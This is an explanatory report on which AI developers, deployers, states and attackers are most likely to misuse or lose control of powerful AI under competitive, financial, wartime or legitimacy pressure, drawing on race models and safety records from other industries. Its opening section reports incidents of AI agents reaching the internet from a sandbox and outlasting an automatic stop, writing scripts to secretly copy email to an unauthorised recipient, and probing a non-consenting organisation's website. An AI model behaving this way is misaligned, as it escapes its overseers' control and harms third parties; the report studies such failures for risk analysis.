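# Which actors are most likely to misuse or lose control of powerful AI systems under pressure

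## What counts as misuse, loss of control and pressure?

Organisations that build or use powerful artificial intelligence (AI) can use a system to cause harm, let it act outside their authority, or lose it to someone who has no right to it. The likelihood of these failures depends partly on the technology, and partly on who holds it, what they stand to lose and who can restrain them. A company short of money or a government at war may take risks with a system that it would refuse in calmer times. The actors most likely to fail may not be the ones whose failure would do the most harm.

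Both questions matter more now that AI systems can do long tasks on their own. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals using the tools available to it. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google unveiled at the end of September 2026, can find critical security flaws in software, check whether an attacker could exploit them, and write and apply a fix, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. The model scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of complex programming work, but only 51.3% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks done from start to finish. Google at first opened it only to a small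 group of security specialists and partners, and could not rule out various risk thresholds in its safety assessment, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### Misuse, loss of control and loss of custody

Misuse is intentional harmful use of an AI system by a person or organisation. In November 2026, for example, the FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, an AI-powered open-source framework, to automate break-ins from reconnaissance to data theft, according to a USA Today report relayed in AND Magazine's *Part 2*. Lawful buyers can also misuse a system, as when a ministry uses one to track peaceful critics.

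Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, defines misuse more broadly, as any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions. This includes wars and even a slow, unplanned decay of institutions. The definition suits a survey of possible disasters but is less useful for comparing actors, because deliberate wrongdoers and careless actors respond to different restraints. For example, better monitoring tools help careless actors but may simply serve the aims of deliberate wrongdoers.

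Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly notice, stop or correct it. In 2026, an OpenAI agent found a way to connect to the internet from a test environment that should have had no connection. Monitoring picked up the activity within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept running for more than two hours, according to ynet, citing Reuters and Bloomberg. This meets the definition because the operators could not stop the agent promptly, even though they noticed the activity quickly.

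The meaning of "loss of control" varies as well. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the United Nations panel describes it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The newspaper uses the term more loosely. One of its examples is an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, which is closer to a near miss. Loss of control can also build up gradually, as performance drifts and human monitoring weakens. Noticing a problem is therefore as important as being able to stop the system, and Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

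Loss of custody happens when a dangerous technology passes to people who have no authority to hold it. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company with a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and sells them abroad. The company still controls its own copy, and no AI system has disobeyed anyone. But an unvetted buyer can now run the model with its safeguards removed, and the company cannot recover the copy. Publishing the weights on purpose is not loss of custody, because the developer has authorised everyone to hold them.

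An actor can be good at preventing one of these failures and still pose a risk of another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss this tension for hypothetical future AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system may work against its makers, but an aligned one will pursue bad ends if bad people direct it, and a would-be dictator could not rely on a system that ignored his orders. The paper argues that alignment methods that do not raise the risk of misuse are possible in principle, but that many current methods plausibly do raise it, and that the same trade-off may exist on a smaller scale for present systems. If this is right, an organisation's skill at making its systems obey is evidence that it can keep control of them, but not that they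 will not be misused.

The hardest cases to classify involve an operator who knowingly gives an agent too much freedom. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, wanted to see whether a group of Gemini agents would break limits to finish a job. It told them never to stop or give up, then asked them to fetch the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that about 40 of them began probing the real website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that had not agreed to take part. Some found their way back to the real site after the testers moved the experiment to a copy. Trajectory Labs says that it never told the agents to break in anywhere. It also admits that it relied too much on the model's built-in safeguards and added none of its own, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*.

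Judged by intention, this was loss of control, because the company did not want an intrusion, though it bears much of the blame for one. If it had expected the agents to attack Epoch AI and welcomed the result, the same instruction would have been misuse. An intermediate case is an operator who foresees the harm and does not want it, but goes ahead because they would lose too much by stopping, which criminal lawyers call recklessness. Pressure tends to make people reckless in this way, so a ranking of actors has to include reckless lapses as well as malicious choices.

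### The actors

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. There are few of them, and companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It helps to separate the leaders from the followers, who train somewhat weaker models and are trying to catch up. Some developers in both groups publish a safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities require which safeguards.

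Open-weight developers release models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Some are also frontier developers. Unlike a developer that hosts its model and can cut off an abuser's access, an open-weight developer cannot reverse a release once thousands of people have copied the file.

Testing contractors, such as Trajectory Labs, test models for dangerous behaviour, either for developers or independently, by putting capable agents into situations that may provoke it. They are small compared with the companies whose systems they handle. Deployers use AI systems in their work, whether or not they built them. A hospital, a bank or a police force can be a deployer, and the great majority of organisations that use AI are in this group.

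State-linked programmes are AI development or use that a government runs, funds or directs, including through contractors and proxies. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, describes major powers building AI into intelligence, command and control, cyber operations and target selection. It adds that governments may work through private contractors or loosely affiliated groups of hackers so they can deny involvement. This makes state-linked programmes harder to distinguish from outside attackers, who are criminals, terrorists and hostile intelligence services with no lawful control over the systems they exploit. Outside attackers must buy, download or steal a capability, or get it by deception.

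One organisation can fill several of these roles. A company may train a leading model, use it to write its own software and sell it to a defence ministry, with different people checking each activity.

### Four kinds of pressure

Competitive pressure is a firm's or state's expectation that it will lose money, position or security to a rival unless it moves faster. The Federation of American Scientists argues that geopolitical competition and commercial pressure both weaken the incentive to slow deployment or to invest in reducing shared risks.

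Financial pressure comes from a shortage of money. A developer that must satisfy its lenders by the end of the quarter may release a product early or dismiss the staff who test it. A company can face financial pressure without competitive pressure, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two.

An actor is under wartime pressure when it is fighting or expects to be attacked soon. Delay then means losing lives and territory, so it becomes hard to justify waiting until a system has passed its tests. The Federation of American Scientists cites Ukraine's use of drones and Russia's rapid work on autonomous weapons as examples of how war speeds up experimental adoption.

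Legitimacy pressure is a threat to an actor's accepted right to rule or operate, such as unrest, a contested election or a scandal. In a government, it affects regime security, which is the ruling group's safety from overthrow, as distinct from the country's safety from attack. The distinction is sharpest in a personalist regime, a dictatorship where one leader decides without effective restraint from the party, army or other institutions. Companies face a similar threat. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had repeatedly lost control of its agents and kept testing despite knowing of gaps in its safeguards. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that OpenAI rejects the allegations as California presents them and objects that the suit targets one company for risks the whole field faces.

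A lawsuit of this kind could make a company more careful, or just more secretive. The effects of the other pressures are uncertain in the same way, and a definition cannot resolve that. The pressures also tend to occur together, because a war drains budgets and can destabilize the government fighting it.

### A way to compare expected harm

To compare such different actors, it helps to break the harm that each is likely to cause over some period, say a year, into four factors:

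Expected harm = access × chance of a harmful choice or lapse × chance that checks fail × severity

Access is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the actor can use the dangerous capability. The second factor is the chance that an actor with access, under the pressure it then faces, chooses to do harm or makes a serious mistake. Checks include everything that could still prevent the damage, from an automatic stop to a court order or a well-defended target. Severity is the average damage if the checks fail, measured in the same unit for every actor. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so they can be multiplied even when they are related. For example, the chance that checks fail has to be the chance for this actor after this kind of harmful choice or mistake.

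Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic.

| | Access | Choice or lapse | Checks fail | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Stressed small regime | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.16 |

The regime is ten times as inclined to fail as the laboratory, and its checks are four times as likely to let the failure through. It still contributes less than half as much expected harm, because it probably lacks the capability and could do less with it. But this order could easily change. If the regime's access rises from 0.1 to 0.25, perhaps through a stolen or freely downloadable model, the two contribute equal expected harm, at 0.40 each. Even with access at 0.1, three such regimes together contribute more (0.48) than the one laboratory, so the ranking also depends on whether it compares single actors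 or whole classes of them.

Counting incidents would give yet another impression. In the example, the regime has a 1.6% chance of causing damage each year and the laboratory has a 0.4% chance, so a complete record kept over many years would contain about four regime incidents for every laboratory incident. Real records are far from complete, and they suffer from reporting bias because outsiders learn of only some actors' failures. A secretive regime will hide more than a company that answers to courts and journalists.

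This decomposition is close to a model that national security agencies have long used and that the Federation of American Scientists applies to AI. In that model, risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat equals intent times capability, so it also has four factors. Capability corresponds roughly to access, vulnerability to the chance that checks fail, and consequence to severity. The important difference is that our decomposition replaces intent with "choice or lapse". A well-meaning laboratory has no harmful intent, so a literal reading of the formula would put the threat from it at zero however careless it was. *Converging Risks* reads the formula less literally. It lists AI developers among the actors to watch and allows that a powerful system may itself become the threat if oversight of it fails. Using "choice or lapse" accounts for carelessness from the start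 and lets the same test apply to a foreign army and a domestic company.

The think tank warns that its formula is only a heuristic. Adversaries adapt, weak points shift in response to defences, and the consequences of one event change how everyone behaves afterwards. The four-factor version has the same weakness, which is clearest under pressure. If a race doubles the laboratory's chance of a lapse to 0.04 and also leads it to cut reviewers, raising the chance that its checks fail to 0.4, its expected harm rises fourfold to 1.6. An analyst who adjusted only the chance of a lapse would get 0.8 and capture only a third of the increase.

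Dependence between actors is harder still to capture. The Federation of American Scientists considers the most significant threats to be those that arise from interaction among actors, which scoring each actor separately leaves out. A laboratory that speeds up may frighten the laboratories behind it into doing the same, and one that loses custody of a model increases the access of everyone who receives a copy. Unless the analyst adds these effects by hand, they count toward the scores of the laboratories that followed and the thieves, not those of the laboratories that sped up or lost the model.

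## Why might competition lead developers to take more risk?

A developer that spends an extra month testing a model gives its rivals a month to catch up. If the first company to build a very powerful system stands to earn most of the money, that delay may seem too long. Researchers have built mathematical models of this pressure, which help to identify the developers that face the most of it. The models cover two ways of taking more risk. A developer can cut its precautions, or it can keep them and build more capable systems faster than anyone learns to make such systems safe.

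### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's system then works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

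A team receives 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The value of e ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. High enmity does not require hatred, since a company that would go bankrupt if it came second could have the same preferences.

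Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can finish first only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. Overtaking therefore gives it a payoff of about s − D, the chance that its hurried system works. If it concedes, the leader's system works with probability s and the second team's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It gains by overtaking when

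s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e, its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for public capabilities. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster and gives the second team an expected payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or concedes. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. But if enmity then rose to 1, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.4.

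### The number of teams and what they know

The results also depend on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. At µ = 1, a team that abandons all precautions can make up the whole difference between the weakest and the strongest possible team. At µ = 5, it can make up only a fifth of that difference.

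The table uses their formulas with enmity set to 0.5. It shows the chance of disaster in equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

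Extra teams usually add to the danger. When capabilities are public, they do so by narrowing the gap between the best two teams. With µ = 1, the average lead falls from about 0.33 with two teams to 0.17 with five. The exception in the table is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

In this private-information case, a team's safety level is proportional to its capability, so the weakest team is the most inclined to cut corners. But the most capable team finishes first, so the weakest team's recklessness harms nobody.

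Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If a team reduces its safety level s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. With n teams, the reduction also adds x/n to the risk of disaster, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), and the team chooses complete safety where that exceeds 1. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous because a leader that knows it has a close rival must respond to that rival rather than to an average one.

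The race also leaves the teams worse off by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for the average team's payoff in this model. With two teams, public capabilities, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the average payoff is 0.44. If both teams chose complete safety, the same team would win and the average payoff would be 0.75. They cannot hold to that choice without an enforceable agreement, because a second team close enough to the leader would gain by cutting its precautions and overtaking it.

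### Moving faster than safety research

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and never see how their rivals respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while both stay at or below the threshold, but once either goes above it, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own progress at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

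Two firms at the threshold can either race or pace themselves by advancing at speed g. If both race, each moves faster by 1 − g and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing even if the other raced too. When the rate is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing cannot last, because a firm that is ahead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival did not. Between these two rates, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

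One example sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the disaster rate is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. Two industries with the same technology and dangers could therefore behave differently.

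A firm's position also affects whether it races. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. The leader waits only if it is not too far above the safety threshold. If safety research is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever. Impatience can also favour racing. A company that might run out of cash next year has little reason to value profits ten years away, so financial pressure could start a race even if no new competitor appears.

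Fudenberg and Koh find that knowing a rival's progress can make a race safer, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion in *Racing to the precipice*. When a firm can hide its internal progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then survives only if the delay before release is short enough. *Racing to the precipice* models a single decision, so a team can use knowledge of a rival only to compete, which makes that knowledge dangerous. In a continuing race, a firm can also use it to detect cheating and retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide because real developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely.

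*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety while competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe that someone else caused, so it may as well try to win. Executives who keep building AI for this reason can therefore be sincere when they warn about it.

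The effect of money depends on the same critical number of competitors. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they can also make it safer, because firms can fund both speed and safety. Above it, they increase the danger. A funding squeeze would therefore be most worrying in an industry with few firms, and rapid investment in a crowded one.

The most detailed numbers come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three laboratories racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the laboratories followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff,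 the race would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. The finding that competition for the commercial prize explains most of the gap between racing and coordination follows partly from that choice. It also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the average share of the gap explained by this competition drops from 65% to 44%. The rest of the gap arises because each laboratory ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

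In Gan's main calculations, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Adding laboratories doesn't change the industry-wide danger at any given pace in these calculations, so the increase comes from the laboratories' incentives.

Models give different predictions of how rivals respond when one company shows restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment to safety. In Gan's model, if one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace, the other two cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. If the first laboratory makes a smaller cut, rivals may speed up. With three laboratories, they slow down only if the commercial prize is worth more than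 three times what each laboratory would keep without it, and with five laboratories this threshold rises to fifteen times. In a crowded industry, a modest voluntary slowdown by one company could therefore lead its rivals to speed up.

### An experiment with human players

People may not behave as a model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to play a race online. Their game builds on *To regulate or not* (2019), a model in which unsafe developers advance faster but risk losing what they have earned.

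Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who played Unsafe half the time under the 60% ceiling had a 30% chance of losing everything.

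The two main predictions the researchers registered in advance both failed. They expected people to play more safely under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% ceiling, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. They also expected a person's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. The share of Unsafe choices was 64% under the 10% ceiling, which they added after seeing early results. A heavier penalty may therefore have discouraged some players, but raising the ceiling from 60% to 90% made no visible difference.

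Their positive findings come from exploratory analysis, which means that they looked for patterns after the main predictions had failed. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that people copied a rival's unsafe move. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just done so. The registered form of the analysis, which allows for differences between pairs of players, gives a weaker association, with a p-value of 0.057. (A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

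The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe in one full specification (p = 0.048). In another, which leaves out each player's first move, the same comparison has a p-value of 0.113. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead link being ahead to more unsafe play. The direction also reverses in two simpler specifications.

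Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made anyone less careful. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas in the models above a disaster harms everyone. The experiment gives moderate support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors, and very little to the idea that being behind causes such behaviour. If developers also copy each other, one company's lapse would make lapses at the others more likely.

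### Does safety slow a developer down?

Both Armstrong's model and the experiment assume that precautions reduce speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this condition explicitly in its model of two competing economies, each of which values its AI capability relative to the other's. Both economies cut alignment work to the minimum if that work slows the growth of capability, but this conclusion does not follow without the condition.

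Probably only some precautions put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Training a system to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to customers, so a developer in a race has a commercial reason to do it. But waiting for outside testers takes time, and turning away suspicious customers reduces revenue, so we should expect competition to weaken precautions like these first. That could leave a developer better at controlling its systems than at preventing their misuse.

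Competition can add to the danger even where precautions cost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a developer moving twice as fast has half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it. The developer therefore knows less about safety at every level of capability, even with the same safety budget. Better safety work can also encourage faster development. In Gan's model, when every laboratory raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only from 75% to 54%.

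A slower pace helps only if people use the time to learn more about safety. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge stops growing, a delay just prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. To judge whether a race is making a developer more dangerous, we need to know what the developer would have done with the extra time.

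### Which developers are under the most pressure?

In the models, the developer most likely to cause a disaster is a leader with a narrow lead. In *Racing to the precipice*, the leader builds the system that may cause the disaster, and the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. If enmity between developers stays the same, a company whose lead shrinks by half can maintain only half the level of safety, regardless of who runs it.

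Close followers create much of the pressure to take risks. In the public-capability version of Armstrong's model, the second team never wins in equilibrium, but the leader has to cut its precautions because the second team could otherwise win. Any disaster would then be attributed to the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, followers race even when the leader is willing to wait for them.

A given lead does less to discourage risk-taking when rivals are hostile. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players, which could be countries, and uses the size of the winner's advantage in place of enmity. A player that loses to a safe rival receives 1 minus that advantage. Governments that expect a rival's victory to mean permanent domination would put the advantage close to 1 and accept much more danger than two companies that could both survive a loss. But that expectation may be wrong.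 The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, which implies that exaggerated fears of losing could cause a race that neither side needs.

These models probably understate the danger from developers further behind. Armstrong and colleagues count only the first powerful system, so a weak team's carelessness has no consequences unless that team wins. But an AI system well short of the frontier can help a criminal break into a company or act outside its operators' authority. A trailing developer with little money and few safeguards may therefore do serious harm without ever winning the race.

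## Do companies in other industries become less safe under strain?

Race models predict that pressure makes developers less careful, and other industries have decades of records that can be used to test this. In most of the best studies, companies under strain became less safe. Injuries and accidents typically rose by 5 to 15%, though in some industries competition did not visibly reduce safety.

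### Shortage of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, because the cost of an accident would distort the margin for the year it happened. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

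That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the effect becomes larger and clearer when Rose compares each airline only with its own record in other years. This counts against the explanation that some managers are bad at both making money and preventing accidents.

Safety at small airlines seems to have been the most sensitive to profits. Among these airlines, a profit margin one percentage point lower was associated with about 2 to 3% more accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to prove this difference, but records of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 support it. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to money, or that regulators may have constrained them more tightly.

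*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examined injuries at 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate rose the next year by 5.6% of the average rate. Only past debt, not future debt, predicted injuries, so the injuries probably didn't cause the debt.

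To get closer to cause and effect, they used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- The credit crisis of 2007–08 squeezed companies whose loans happened to fall due.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

Injuries fell when companies' cash flow increased and rose when it decreased. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow corresponded to an 8 to 12% change in the injury rate. Each test has weaknesses. In the credit crisis test, injury trends at the affected and unaffected workplaces already differed beforehand, and the oil test covers only 19 oil companies. But it is hard to think of a single alternative explanation that fits all three results.

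Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury also cost the company roughly $99,000, though they warn that this figure depends on many assumptions. A company short of cash may cut safety spending even when the cut will cost it more later. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous when a company broke the terms of a loan and its creditors pushed it to cut costs.

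### Targets just within reach

Even a financially healthy company can feel pressure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined injury rates in a sample of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. It focused on companies that met forecasts exactly or beat them by no more than two cents a share, because managers have often strained to get such results. These companies had an injury rate about 12% higher than others, according to the researchers' summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). In the raw figures, one in 24 of their workers was injured, compared with one in 27 elsewhere (UCLA Anderson Review, *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*).

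Some companies must have hit the forecast by luck, so the method identifies pressure only roughly. It also cannot measure safety spending directly, because companies don't report it separately. Later research found a similar pattern in harm to people outside the company. US companies released 15% more toxic substances in quarters when they were close to their profit targets than in quarters when the target was out of reach or easily beaten, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

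Airlines may follow the same pattern. Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were either far above or far below their recent performance. Brigham Young University reports that an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that profits deviated from the target in either direction. This seems to conflict with Rose's finding that lower profits went with more accidents, but the two studies measure different things, since an airline can have a low margin and still be close to its target. So it is unclear whether a failing company is more dangerous than one that is about to succeed.

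### Inspectors who need customers

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million exhaust tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. Most of the stations were private garages. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could attract drivers with an easy pass but not with a lower price. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, so failing a car could lose the garage profitable repair work.

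Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

The researchers inferred cheating from where the increase appeared and did not observe it directly. Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, and the rules made this easier with cars from 1996–2000 than with later ones.

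| Comparison | Change in pass rate per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | about 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garage | no clear change |

Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. This makes it unlikely that areas with many stations simply had cleaner cars or more skilful mechanics.

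New garages responded to rivals four times as strongly as established ones, and 40% of them closed within a year. But with no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter, with a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than that of established garages. These estimates suggest that a new garage becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five close rivals, and the average was 1.6.

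### From strain to accident

Managers under pressure often cut safety spending first because the savings are immediate, while the benefits of safety are slow to appear and hard to measure. They may put off maintenance. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw recount that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the explosion on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

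Heavier workloads also make work less safe, because workers have less time to take precautions and, if their hours are longer, less time to rest. Caskey and Ozel found that in companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries rose with both output per worker and cuts to the budgets that include training and oversight.

Most of these shortcuts cause no accident the first time, which makes the next one easier to accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. The shuttle had returned safely each time, so they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

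A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fault had a 2% chance of destroying a space shuttle on each flight, there would still be a 62% chance of 24 successful flights in a row, the number the shuttle program completed before Challenger's last flight. People working under a deadline have a strong incentive to treat such a run as proof that the fault is harmless.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

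Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month inquiry by Democratic majority staff.

The pressure came from Airbus, which had launched a competing aircraft, the A320neo. Boeing responded by cutting costs and holding to its schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

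The new plane had software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing expected pilots to recognise and correct any malfunction, although most of them did not know the software existed. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to such a malfunction, compared with the four seconds assumed in official guidance. Boeing did not share this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

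Pressure made a serious mistake at Boeing more likely, and it also weakened the FAA oversight that might have caught it. Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, much as New York's garages inspected the cars of people whose business they wanted. The FAA also made decisions in Boeing's favour after its own inspectors had recommended otherwise, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

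Boeing seems to have come to accept the warning from the ten-second test. But withholding the test result from the regulator is closer to recklessness than to the normalisation of deviance, because the engineers Vaughan studied sincerely believed that the risk was acceptable.

One disaster cannot show how often competition leads to such failures, and Airbus faced the same rivalry in those years without a comparable disaster. The case does show that a company's size offers limited protection. Boeing was not short of money when it designed the plane, but the fear of losing sales was enough to compromise safety.

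### Where competition did not reduce safety

From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors before and after these sales with reactors that were not sold, and found that safety improved. A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is idle. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014) explains that plant managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding incidents.

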